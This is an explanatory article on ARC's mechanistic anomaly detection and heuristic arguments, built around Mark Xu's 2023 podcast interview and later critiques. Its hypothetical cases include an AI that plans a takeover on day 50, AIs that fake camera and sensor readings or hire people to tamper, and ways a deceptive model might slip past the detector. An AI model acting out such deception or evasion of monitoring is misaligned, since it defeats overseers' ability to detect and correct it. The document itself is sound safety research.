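# Mark Xu on mechanistic anomaly detection and heuristic arguments (AXRP episode 23, 2023)

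## The 2023 interview and an AI that behaves well until day 50

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way to catch dangerous behaviour in an AI system without knowing in advance what that behaviour will look like. People first study how the system produces its outputs in cases where they trust the results. They then raise an alarm whenever it produces an output in some other way, even if the output looks ordinary. Researchers informally call the way a system produces a behaviour its "mechanism". Nobody has defined the term exactly yet, and much of the research is an attempt to do so.

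The proposal comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does mostly theoretical work on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests. Mark Xu, a researcher there, explained it to Daniel Filan on the AI X-risk Research Podcast in July 2023. Xu gave a one in seven chance that everything would work out roughly as planned within about five years, and thought the most likely outcome was that ARC would get nothing. Most of the conversation uses small invented cases. This fits how ARC works, since its researchers drop an algorithm once they see any plausible story of how it eventually breaks, and an invented case can provide that story before anyone has built the algorithm.

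### From widgets to reasoning

Xu began with the example of a factory that makes widgets. The owner can't say what a bad widget is but knows that the average widget is good. She measures every widget in several ways and holds back any that is more than a few standard deviations from normal on two or more measurements (a standard deviation is the typical spread around the average). This is ordinary anomaly detection. The owner can use it without defining "bad", but she has to hope that bad widgets will have unusual measurements.

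Measurements of the outcome may not reveal harm done by a capable AI. Xu imagined a system that has killed everyone while making heartbeat monitors and cameras show healthy people. A person locked in a box, with access to every sensor ever made, could not tell whether anyone else was alive. More careful measurement does not help here, so ARC wants to look at the reasoning that led to the outcome.

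Xu hoped to catch two failures at once. Suppose engineers reward an AI for measurable signs of success, such as living people on a camera feed and written notes of approval. In one failure, which researchers call deceptive alignment, the AI was never motivated by those signs and behaves well in training only because it expects to gain by acting differently later. In the other, the signs do motivate the AI, but it finds a new way to produce them. In Filan's version, it builds humanoid robots to stand in front of the camera and writes the notes itself. Alignment researchers have tended to treat the two as separate problems. Xu suspected that they are more closely related than people think, because in both the AI has stopped selecting its actions by the mechanism it used in training. A detector for that change would not need separate tests for deception and hacked sensors. Xu left open whether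 it would be easier to build.

Faked signals are an instance of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when a plan could fool both the sensors and the human observers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a security system whose AI searches for actions after which it predicts the cameras will show a good scene. Some actions achieve this by tampering with the cameras. To predict correctly what a camera will show after tampering, the model must in some sense have registered the tampering. One could try to extract that information by training a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions, on cases simple enough for people to know the answers. But two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. One translates the model's picture of the situation into human terms, and the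 other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the video would mislead the person, which is when the reporter is needed. The report recommends extra sensors as a precaution but does not rely on them, since a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all.

### Day 50

Filan objected with the case of an AI that goes through the same plan every day. The plan is to behave well until day 50, then take over the world. Each day, the AI checks the date and does whatever the plan lists for it. Filan asked why the takeover would count as a new mechanism when the AI runs the same plan on day 3 and day 50.

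Xu had training cover dates up to about day 40 and the AI stay in use until day 60, so testing finds nothing wrong. The program first checks whether the day is earlier than 50, and attacks if it isn't. Any adequate explanation of why the AI never attacked in training has to include the fact that this check always returned true there. On day 50 the check returns false, so the explanation no longer accounts for what the system is doing. The detector can flag this anomaly without anyone knowing what the other branch of the program leads to.

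A widget-style detector that looks only at the date goes off on day 41, the first date outside the training range, and on every day after that. One that looks only at behaviour doesn't go off until the attack has begun. The check still returns true on days 41 to 49, so a detector tied to the explanation doesn't go off until day 50, when the check first returns false. That leaves a chance to stop the AI before it acts.

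In Xu's standard picture, people then take the system offline and retrain it on the case where it went wrong. His colleague Paul Christiano had described their joint approach in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), where he admitted that this response will sometimes be inadequate. Shutting a system down could itself cause a catastrophe, or people might be unable to judge the flagged case even with time to study it.

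Flagging every changed constant would also raise false alarms, because many things stay constant in training and then change harmlessly. Xu's example was a system that has only seen dates before 2023 and is then used in 2024, where such a rule would flag the new year. Filan pointed out that a change like this can affect much of a system's behaviour, and recalled Bing's chatbot Sydney, whose users insisted that the year was 2023 when no user in its training had said anything like that. The alarm on day 50 therefore means that something previously constant has changed, and a person still has to find out whether the change matters. ARC has continued to use this kind of example. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) illustrates deceptive alignment with a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

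### Listing what the system has done before

Xu divided the problem in two. In the in-distribution half, new cases come from the same source, and in the same proportions, as the training cases. He thought a crude procedure might be enough for this half. People assemble a clean set, made up of cases in which they are confident that the system did nothing bad, and list every mechanism in it. They then flag and inspect any later output that comes from a mechanism not on the list. If the mechanism is harmless, they add it to the list. If the AI has tried to attack someone, they retrain it.

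The list is useful because testing alone can't rule out very rare attacks. Suppose a system attacks at random in one case out of a million, and people have watched a million cases. The chance that they saw no attack is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so a clean record is weak evidence against that attack rate. It is almost no evidence against a rate of one in a billion, which would produce a clean record 99.9% of the time, and Xu wanted to handle rates as low as one in a trillion. But if the attack mechanism never ran in the clean set, it isn't on the list, so its first use sets off the alarm.

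Xu estimated a false-alarm rate on the order of one in a million. He argued that a harmless mechanism common enough to cause frequent false alarms would have turned up somewhere in the million cases, and would already be on the list.

This is right for a single rare mechanism. If the mechanism occurs with probability p, the chance that it is absent from n clean cases and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)^n. This chance is highest when p is about 1/n, where it is roughly 0.37 in a million for a million clean cases. A mechanism ten times as common would almost certainly have appeared in the clean cases already, and one ten times as rare would seldom occur.

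A complicated system may have many rare mechanisms, which can cause false alarms. If it has a thousand harmless ones, each occurring once in a million cases, about 370 will be missing from the list, and the next case will use one of those with a probability of about 1 in 2,700. With 100,000 such mechanisms, which together account for a tenth of everything the system does, about 1 case in 27 raises a false alarm. Xu's remedy was to sample more data and retrain, which works well on these numbers. With ten million clean cases, the thousand mechanisms cause a false alarm only about once in 22 million cases. But if the system also has even rarer mechanisms, those become the main source of false alarms. How much this matters depends on whether people have time to inspect each alarm. Xu pictures the in-distribution world as one where things do not change too fast and people can take their time.

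The procedure also depends heavily on the clean set containing no attacks. If an attack went unnoticed there, its mechanism would end up on the approved list. Xu acknowledged that he was assuming this wouldn't happen.

### Leaving out parts of an explanation

A tidy list of mechanisms is itself a simplification. Xu did not expect anyone to be able to look at a program and count seven distinct mechanisms in it. He expected a layered mess of mechanisms that split and interact. Christiano's post therefore puts the test in terms of explanations. It assumes that researchers can find an explanation of the system's behaviour on the clean set, made of parts that they can keep or leave out. (ARC's candidate for such an explanation is the heuristic argument, a checkable, proof-like object that supports an estimate without proving it.)

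The test uses a small number ε, larger than the share of the behaviour on the clean set that could have had a bad cause. A sub-explanation is the full explanation with some of its mechanisms left out. It is "plausibly good" if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the clean set. The test flags a new case if any plausibly good sub-explanation fails to account for it.

This test is conservative. Bad mechanisms make up less than ε of the clean behaviour, so the sub-explanation that contains all the good mechanisms and none of the bad ones must be among the plausibly good ones. Since nobody knows which one it is, the test requires every plausibly good sub-explanation to account for the new case, which ensures that the right one does.

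In the simplest version there are N separate mechanisms with probabilities p₁ to p_N, and a set of them is plausibly good if its probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N). Suppose three mechanisms produce 70%, 29.95% and 0.05% of the behaviour, and ε is 0.1%, so a set must account for at least 99.9%. (In the interview, Xu similarly spoke of explaining 99.9% of the variance.) Leaving out the rarest mechanism keeps 99.95%, which is enough, so the test flags any case that depends on that mechanism. Leaving out the middle one keeps only 70.05%, which is too little, so cases that depend on the middle mechanism pass. The test flags the day-50 AI, as intended, because a sub-explanation that holds the date check fixed at "true" accounts for all of its behaviour in training but not for its behaviour on day 50.

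Christiano gave an example in which the test raises false alarms. In it, ε is one in a billion, and a billion equally common mechanisms produce the behaviour, such as a billion slightly different ways of representing that objects stay where they are. Suppose an ordinary case depends on mechanism number 79927168. Leaving out that mechanism loses a billionth of the explanation, which ε allows, so the test flags the case just as it would flag tampering. The same is true whichever mechanism a case depends on, so with these figures the test would flag every ordinary case. Christiano called such false alarms mild and "extremely manageable". He suggested making ε smaller, or having the AI propose plans whose reasons are distributed as they were in training. Halving ε would remove the alarms in his example, but this is legitimate only if the clean set is clean to the same standard, and it is hard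 to check a set for faults at a rate of one in two billion.

He also noted that the choice of parts matters. Leaving out a mechanism has to resemble dropping a term from a sum. If a sub-explanation could exclude any individual case, it could always exclude the new one with almost no loss, and the test would flag every new case.

### When deception is part of the normal reason

Commenters on Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) on the AI Alignment Forum looked for cases where the proposal would fail. Vikrant Varma suggested one in which deceptive reasoning already shapes a model's outputs during training, perhaps because the model has read ARC's post on anomaly detection. Deception would then be part of the explanation for the model's normal behaviour, so a later betrayal would seem to happen for the normal reason. *ARC's research agenda*, a later critical post on LessWrong,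 makes much the same objection, arguing that the detector finds nothing anomalous in a deceptively aligned model because the model acts for "the usual reason" throughout training.

Christiano was not sure he had fully understood the example, but he thought the test could handle it. Suppose the model decides in every case whether to tell the truth or turn on its operators, and in training it always decides to tell the truth. A good explanation of its training behaviour will include that fact. Replacing the decision with the constant "tell the truth" leaves the training behaviour unchanged, so the sub-explanation containing that constant is plausibly good. If the model decides to lie in a new case, this sub-explanation can't account for the lie, so the test flags the output. The argument is the same as in the day-50 case, except that the model makes a decision instead of checking the date.

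I find this convincing as far as it goes, would be the natural verdict if deceptive reasoning produced only that one constant answer.

In a real model, the same reasoning might also determine how cautious an answer is or which details it omits. Holding all of that reasoning constant would then leave part of the training behaviour unexplained, so the sub-explanation would have to hold constant only the part about betrayal. Nobody knows whether explanations of large networks can be divided that finely. Christiano granted that the discussion would stay "a bit vague" until ARC had a satisfactory notion of heuristic argument.

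Ramana Kumar, another commenter, objected that no counterexample could succeed. It would need a model that knows something is wrong while the usual explanation of its output still applies, and ARC seemed to be defining "knows" in a way that ruled this out. Christiano replied that people can look for cases where a model intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms but no heuristic argument distinguishes them. Once the method exists, they can also test it on networks with known backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone planted on purpose. He thought the plan was hard to evaluate, but not unfalsifiable, because its last step depends on details of the first.

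### A journalist AI and a coup

Filan raised the opposite problem, where the AI ought to do something new. Rare events happen even when the distribution of cases never changes. Suppose an AI works as a journalist, and after a million ordinary stories someone attempts a coup in Russia and calls it off 24 hours later. The AI can't cover the story if the detector flags its response, but a detector that lets new responses through might also let through a dangerous one.

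Xu answered that an AI can handle a new input with the same mechanism it used before. An AI that has learned to add can use the same algorithm on larger numbers than it has ever seen, and the detector should not flag this. Similarly, the journalist AI can describe what its cameras show and send the report to the newspaper, as it always has. The detector should flag the AI if it starts inventing the story, or hides the coup out of some allegiance to Russia.

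The 1 − ε test makes this reply more concrete. If the AI adds column by column and carries digits, nearly every sum in training depended on those steps, so no plausibly good sub-explanation can leave them out. The same steps also account for the larger sum. If the AI had instead memorised a table of answers, no entry would account for a sum missing from the table.

Filan remained sceptical. He replaced the journalist with a robot in the Russian military command that has to work out how to respond to a mutiny in its own army, having never thought about anything like it. A person learning chess similarly starts thinking about tempo and position for the first time. The reasoning in these cases stays the same only at a very high level of description, and at that level the day-50 AI also does the same thing every day, which is to wait until it can take over. Xu called the objection "extremely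 valid" and added his own example, in which a meteor is heading for Earth and people want the AI to do something unprecedented to deflect it, but not to notice that everyone is distracted and start a rebellion. Both responses are new, and Filan could not see what notion of mechanism would tell them apart. Xu suggested narrowing what the detector examines, so that the AI may plan in new ways and the detector checks only why the result looks good to the people judging it.

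## A guarded diamond and two sensors that can be tampered with

Xu explained the narrower detector with an example from the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the vault through cameras. The diamond stands for a person who is alive, healthy and happy, and the camera image stands for the signs of this that people can observe.

Suppose no robber came during training, so the diamond stayed where it was, but one comes afterward. The AI can build a wall to stop him, or it can let him take the diamond and hack the cameras so that they keep showing it. The AI has never done either before, so an alarm that flags any new behavior would go off in both cases, leaving the AI no permitted way to deal with the robber.

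In the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano considered this much more severe than the false alarms from a billion equally common mechanisms. He thought it might be acceptable where the worry is deceptive alignment, because people can supervise the AI whenever a situation is unfamiliar. It is not acceptable for eliciting latent knowledge, which has to work on unfamiliar plans. Vaniver, commenting on the post, thought wanting an AI to do things for unusual reasons was the typical important case.

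### For the normal reason, for any reason

An image of a diamond is a precise arrangement of perhaps a million pixels, which random pixels would almost never form. Xu says cameras show such images because the world contains objects, one of them is a diamond, and cameras reflect what is in front of them. This is the normal reason for the image, the mechanism that produced it on the clean set.

Christiano applied the idea to a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but no longer for the reason it did in training, which was that light kept reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. He argued that the normal explanation would fail even if the replica were correct to the last atom. Atoms normally stay put because small disturbances don't dislodge them, whereas here someone removed them all and put matching ones in their place.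 He was willing to make this a definition, so that if the diamond stays on camera for the normal reason, nothing the robber did counts as stealing it.

Xu told Filan that the detector should accept any reason for the diamond still being there, as long as the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. The AI may fight a complicated military campaign, for example, as long as people then look alive on camera because they are alive.

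Xu's simplest attempt was to have the detector ignore the AI's planning. He imagined a policy that proposes an action, a predictor that works out what the cameras will show, and a network that decides whether the image contains a diamond. The detector would examine only the predictor and the image network. Filan tested this with a devil who will take the diamond unless the AI beats him at chess. The AI has never thought about chess, but that thinking would happen in the policy, which the detector ignores. Filan replied that someone would then have to either find the evaluating part inside a network trained as a whole, which looks about as hard as finding mechanisms in the first place, or build the network with that division. Xu wanted to do neither. A separate evaluator would be enough if its predictions were as good as the policy's, but he could not say how anyone would know this and did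 not find the hope particularly plausible.

It would not have solved the problem anyway, because the predicted chain of events from the action to the image still includes a chess game or a wall that never appeared in training. Xu agreed that this was probably a different mechanism.

### Two sensors on half the time

Christiano saw no fix if there is only one sensor. The normal reason for its reading is a whole chain of causes, from nobody trying to steal the diamond down to the pixels, and nothing singles out the link where the diamond is safe. A second sensor can single out that link, because the diamond is where the causes of the two readings meet.

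Xu used a camera and a scale. In training the diamond is present half the time, so each sensor is on in 50% of cases. If the two were unrelated, both would be on in 25% of cases. In fact both are on in 50%, because the diamond turns on both. Covariance measures this gap. Count "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, and subtract the product of the averages from the average of the product:

Cov(camera, scale) = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

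Covariance is defined over a set of cases, so it makes little sense to ask whether two sensors are correlated on one new input. Xu instead asked whether both sensors are on now for the same reason they were both on in training.

Sensors also misfire. Suppose that in a million cases, the diamond turns on both sensors about 500,000 times, and noise turns on both with no diamond present once. Under the 1 − ε test with Xu's figure of 99.9%, a sub-explanation may miss about 500 of the cases where both sensors are on. It can therefore leave out "both noises at once", which accounts for a single case, but not "the diamond turns on both", which accounts for nearly all of them.

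If someone now manipulates the noise in both sensors, the test flags the input. The sub-explanation that leaves out simultaneous noise explained all but two millionths of the behaviour in training, but it explains none of the behaviour on this input.

### Five levers at a dollar each

In Xu's next example, a robber is on his way, and a predictor takes as input the positions of five levers, all off. Pulling levers 1, 2 and 3 together builds a wall that stops him. Lever 4 turns on the first sensor, and lever 5 turns on the second. Each lever costs $1, so a search for the cheapest way to have both sensors on will choose levers 4 and 5 for $2 over the wall for $3. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes this as a general danger wherever corrupting the measurements is easier than achieving the goal.

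The 99.9% rule alone would flag both actions. Nobody built a wall in training, so a sub-explanation can leave out "the wall keeps the diamond safe" and still explain the training data equally well, but it then can't explain why the sensors are on after someone builds one.

ARC's solution requires the sub-explanation to separately explain why each sensor is on for this input, while still covering 99.9% of the training cases in which both sensors were on. Among the sub-explanations that do this, the test uses the one that explains the least about why both sensors are on together. If that one doesn't explain why both are on together, the test flags the action.

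In the wall case, only the diamond can explain why the first sensor is on, and the diamond is there only because of the wall, so the sub-explanation has to include "the wall keeps the diamond safe". It already had to include "the diamond turns on both sensors". Together these imply that both sensors are on, so the wall passes.

With levers 4 and 5, each sensor has its own explanation. Nothing connects the two except "both noises at once", which the sub-explanation is free to leave out. The conjunction stays unexplained and the test flags the tampering. (The trick depends on accepting that each sensor is on without having to conclude that both are, which ordinary logic forbids.)

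Xu said it wouldn't really matter if the AI pulled all five levers, since the diamond would be safe. The test as described would still raise an alarm, because levers 4 and 5 explain the two sensors separately and the sub-explanation can again leave out the wall. This false alarm does little harm here, because pulling only levers 1 to 3 also protects the diamond and costs $2 less.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the same test to a world with exact rules. The game of life is a grid of live and dead cells that changes step by step, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Two sensors lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. In the post's example, each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, so by chance the second should fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of steps. It does so on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often,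 because a glider takes 100 steps to travel between them.

The problem of the wall arises here when a "glider gun", a pattern that emits a stream of gliders, happens to form. In training, gliders came directly from the random starting grid, so a plain anomaly test rejects the gun's gliders even though they are real. The added requirement is meant to pick out the latest common cause of the two sensors firing, which is a glider passing both, whatever produced it. If one glider passes the first sensor and a different one passes the second, the test should flag the case. ARC hoped for these results but wrote that it was "just not sure if it will work".

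### "The AI wanted it"

Filan objected that a capable AI usually gets what it tries to get, so "the AI wanted it to look as if the diamond was there" would explain both sensor readings at once, just as the diamond's presence did. Xu answered that the explanation needs more detail, because wanting a result does not imply that a particular action will produce it. The explanation has to include how the action worked, which was by manipulating one sensor and then the other. He added that in training, one could assume the AI never manipulated both sensors at once and lose almost nothing. Xu was not sure how accurate this reply was. He granted that there is a compelling case for treating "the AI wanted X" as a valid argument for why X happened, and he called the area confusing.

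Christiano's version of the test suggests a further reply, that a shared cause need not defeat the test if it was rare in the clean set. In his diagram, a single event, the robber's tampering, affects both sensors. The sub-explanation keeps the link from tampering to each sensor but can drop the link from tampering to their covariance, because tampering contributed so little in training. But an AI that always wants the diamond to appear safe had that aim in every training case, so that shared cause was not rare.

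Xu recognised that if the AI has been trying to make things look good all along, it's unclear how anyone would know that the clean set is clean. He suggested starting from a randomly initialised policy, which is a network before any training. Its actions are incoherent, so it can't hack all the sensors, and a diamond that shows up on camera is really there. People could then check whether the diamond appears for the same reason under the trained policy. He said he didn't quite know what was going on here.

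The comparison provides a trustworthy starting point. But a random policy doesn't build walls or win chess games either, so a trained policy that defends the diamond honestly will also keep it on camera in new ways. People still need the two-sensor test to tell these ways from tampering, and the clean set was supposed to support that test.

Xu thought it simpler to consider only systems that predict what will happen, as in the lever case, and not systems that act. Filan noted that this assumes the predictor is trying to predict and not to fool anyone. Xu agreed that the assumption was unrealistic in various cases.

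### A sixth camera

The test relies on the relationships between sensors staying as they were in training, and a helpful AI might change them. Filan imagined two people who watch camera feeds and judge whether humanity is flourishing. The AI keeps them from falling ill, helps them concentrate and gets them to talk to each other. Their judgments become more accurate and probably more alike. Almost anything good an AI does, such as making electronics more reliable, might have a similar effect.

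Xu said he wasn't sure what the answer was. As a baseline, the AI would protect people from outside threats, and people would do all the work of improving sensors. They could still ask for things that had come up in training, such as a strawberry to eat or some iron, to appear in front of them for the normal reason. He found it unclear how they would ask for a better camera, or whether that was a problem.

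If changes come slowly, people can check after each one that everyone is still alive and then retrain the AI with the new sensors. Suppose there are five cameras and someone adds a sixth. By default the AI ignores it, because the mechanisms that define "this person is alive" involve only the first five. To include it, people use the first five cameras to build a new clean set that covers all six. They would be in trouble if they replaced every camera at once and no longer knew how any of them worked. Xu thought the gradual method should work, though he had not worked through it in detail and mostly considered the question out of scope. The method suits a new camera, which someone installs on a known date, better than it suits two observers whose health slowly improves.

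### Matolcsi's nanobots

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. After leaving, he published *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a series of sceptical posts that ARC recommended to its own readers. In the post on mechanistic anomaly detection, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any boundary could count this as the usual reason the diamond appears on camera and still exclude tampering. He expected false alarms whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish cases. He wasn't sure the disagreement meant anything, since nobody had a working algorithm or knew what one would look like.

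Even a detector only for deception would need a clean set. Matolcsi thought it was probably impossible to collect one that was both diverse enough and free of misbehaviour, because a deceptive model might already have been doing small, invisible harm during training.

ARC often worked on an easier problem called safe distillation, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer. The detector has to flag when a fast, untrusted model departs from that answer, without taking longer than the fast model does. This setup makes clear what counts as an anomaly, but Matolcsi doubted that it helped much. Suppose the slow model plays chess by working through every possible continuation, and the fast one is a neural network that plays very well. They often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the exhaustive search.

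For the problem of the wall, he described a proposal that relies on half-finished tampering being visible. If someone deletes half of an honest guard's actions, the robber may get the diamond, but then every camera shows an empty vault. If the same is done to a tampering AI's actions, one camera may show a diamond while another shows none. A model that predicts camera images could therefore be run on parts of a plan, and a mismatch between the predicted images would expose tampering. This works for the levers because lever 4 alone turns on only one sensor, while levers 1 and 2 alone turn on neither.

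Matolcsi thought the idea clever but saw several difficulties. The number of subsets doubles with every action, so a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion, although he expected an efficient search could handle that many. He was more worried about an AI that hires people to tamper with the cameras, or builds another AI to do it. Carrying out half of such a plan would probably lead to complete tampering or none, so there would be no mismatch. One might instead delete parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with the first camera". But an honest guard's success also depends on facts like gravity being constant, and Matolcsi had no idea whether the predicted images would still agree with such a fact deleted.

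The proposal also fails when the robber can tamper with the cameras. Suppose the AI builds a wall and protects both cameras from him. If we remove the wall and the protection of one camera, the robber takes the diamond. The protected camera then shows an empty vault, while the one he tampered with shows a diamond, so the test flags an AI that did its job. Matolcsi reported that ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

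ARC staff have answered some of this. In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one of them listed false alarms among the biggest objections and described anomaly detection as a proof of concept that ARC might revise. In 2026 a commenter who had returned to ARC agreed that an AI which builds another AI can't be certain that the new one is aligned. The commenter said ARC could offer the first AI good alignment techniques but couldn't guarantee that the AIs it built would be safe. Neither reply explains how a detector would let the nanobots through and stop the hacked cameras.

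An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC had mostly set the work aside for the time being. He added that Matolcsi's posts predated much of what ARC now considers central. Christiano, who announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he was its executive director again, still believed that explaining a regularity would help people define an AI's goals by what causes that regularity. He wrote that ARC had not spent much time on this recently because finding explanations at all would probably be the bottleneck.

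## Heuristic arguments: twin primes, an extra AND gate and a hash sum

Both the 1 − ε test and the two-sensor test need an explanation that someone can write down, check and break into parts. A mathematical proof would do, but Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, expected proofs to be out of reach for many questions about modern machine learning, so they turned to heuristic arguments.

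A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "not settled". Without a valid proof, it always returns "not settled". A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments, and always returns a number, even when the set is empty. It has to accept a set because no single argument is final. If Alice gives a reason to expect a high value and Bob gives a reason to expect a low one, the estimate should reflect both.

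The starting point is the presumption of independence. If nobody has pointed out a relation between X and Y, the estimator multiplies their averages:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

If an argument then points out that X and Y are related, the estimator adds their covariance, which makes the answer exact:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The simplest way to apply this to a neural network is to carry only averages from each step to the next. Xu told Filan that this probably works well on a network before training, whose parts have no consistent relation to each other. It fails when the network squares a quantity that varies. Suppose z is 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so its average is 0. The default rule gives 0 × 0 = 0 for the average of z², but z² is always 1. The difference is the covariance of z with itself, which an argument that accounted for z's variation would add to the estimate.

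Relations can also involve three or more quantities. Cumulant propagation, the best general method in the 2022 paper, tracks the relations included in the arguments and sets the rest to zero. By mid-2023 ARC had a variant called reductant propagation, which Xu said was more accurate on most kinds of circuit they had tried.

One could also average the network's output over a thousand random inputs, which is often more reliable. But this works equally well on a program scrambled beyond recognition, so it can't explain the output. Christiano and colleagues wanted estimates that follow from the program's structure, though they could not formally define how these differ from sampling. Checking every possible input would count as an explanation, but a bad one, because each of the many steps would seem to work out by coincidence.

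### Six properties

Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator with six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y (linearity).
- For any proof that X is at least 0, there is a matching heuristic argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments come with it (respect for proofs).
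- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

The fourth and sixth are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "relates". The authors knew of no estimator with all six properties.

Simple candidates for an estimator fail basic tests. One candidate returns the midpoint of whatever bounds people have proved. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the four combinations is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but the midpoint rule gives each a probability of 1/2, for a total of 2.

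The only requirement cumulant propagation fails is respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and the covariance is 0.9 for X and Y and also for Y and Z. If nobody has worked out the covariance of X and Z, cumulant propagation sets it to 0. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, although the average of a square can't be negative. Replacing negative answers with 0 would discard the information behind them and could break linearity.

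### Twin primes and Fermat's cubes

Number theorists have long made estimates of this kind informally. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/ln²N, so there should be about N/ln²N pairs up to N. That number grows without limit, which suggests there are infinitely many pairs, though nobody has proved this.

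The estimate can be wrong by chance. It predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four. It can also be wrong because x being prime changes the chance that x + 2 is prime. A prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers this factor from 2 to 1.5, because when x is not a multiple of 3, x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time. Divisibility by 5 lowers it to about 1.41, and the larger primes bring it to about 1.32, which is the correction of about 30% that Christiano and colleagues report.

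For the pair x and x + 1, the same default gives the same estimate, N/ln²N, and again predicts infinitely many pairs with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair in which both are prime. The probability of 1 accounted for chance, but not for the possibility that someone would notice a relation between the two numbers.

Filan thought these arguments had succeeded mainly in number theory. Xu and his co-authors had sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in the field and estimated they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard they were judging their own arguments.

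ARC also looked for striking facts with no short heuristic argument behind them. Xu said ARC conjectures that an explanation never needs to be much longer than the phenomenon it explains. The closest thing to an exception he gave was the n = 3 case of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. If nth powers were scattered at random, the chance of any solution would be 2.8% for n = 4 and 0.14% for n = 5. For n = 3, the same method predicts infinitely many solutions, but only about one up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million.

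In fact there are none, because the solutions would not be independent. A single solution would generate an infinite family through a complicated formula, and every large solution would come from a smaller one this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This argument lowers the estimate from 1 to 0, but Xu said it is essentially the proof, which is long.

Whether that counts against the conjecture depends on how surprising the lack of solutions is. The probability of finding none up to a million is about 5%, which is hardly low enough to need an explanation. Each hundredfold increase in range adds only one more expected solution, so a search would have to reach numbers about 28 digits long before the probability of finding none fell to one in a million. For a search that long, the argument explaining the result could also be long. Xu was not sure whether the case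 supported the conjecture or undermined it.

The naive estimate is usually more accurate than this. It also predicts that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has infinitely many but widely spaced solutions. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, and no one proved him wrong until 1988. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

### Why not maximum entropy?

Filan asked why ARC didn't use the established maximum entropy method, which picks the most uncertain probability distribution that fits the known facts. Each new argument would add a fact and produce a new distribution. The method works well for X, Y and Z. It sets the missing covariance to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate for the square from −1.2 to 0.42.

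Xu objected with the example of a circuit that has two wires, A and B, each carrying 0 or 1 to the output. With no other information, maximum entropy treats them as independent fair coins. Xu said that if someone adds an AND gate, C, which is on when A and B are both on and isn't connected to anything else, maximising entropy over everything in the circuit would raise the probability that each wire is on to "0.6 or whatever" and make the wires slightly correlated, although C has no effect on the output.

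The standard method doesn't do this. A and B determine C, so adding C leaves the joint entropy unchanged, and the maximum still has A and B independent at 1/2. The distortion appears if C's entropy counts a second time. Let p be the probability that C is on, and let the other three combinations of A and B share the rest equally. The quantity to maximise is then

H(A,B) + H(C) = 2h(p) + (1 − p) ln 3

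where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The maximum is at p = 1/(1 + √3), or about 0.366, which puts A and B at about 0.577 each. Independent wires at 0.577 would both be on 33.3% of the time instead of 36.6%, so there is a slight correlation. Neither the interview nor the 2022 paper contains this calculation, but it comes close enough to Xu's figures that he may have had something similar in mind. With ten copies of the useless gate, A and B rise to 0.65.

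The example therefore fails as an objection to the method Filan described. It does work against methods that add up the entropies of separate parts of a circuit, which are tempting because the full joint distribution of a large circuit is too big to store. Xu's broader complaint was that maximum entropy lets later steps of a computation change the starting assumptions. Even the standard method does this when a fact about C is added. For example, if C is on half the time, the probabilities that A and B are on each rise to 2/3. Xu wanted heuristic arguments to run only forward, from premises to conclusions.

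His second reason seems stronger to me. The two-sensor test has to accept A and accept B without accepting "A and B". No probability distribution allows this, because if A and B are each certain, so is the pair. A heuristic estimator might allow it, since it reaches only the conclusions covered by its arguments. Assuming independence by default would not be enough, because multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 × 1 = 1. The explanation also has to leave out simultaneous misfires, as before. Xu added that even working out which states of a large circuit are logically possible is probably too hard in general.

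### Choosing the positive terms

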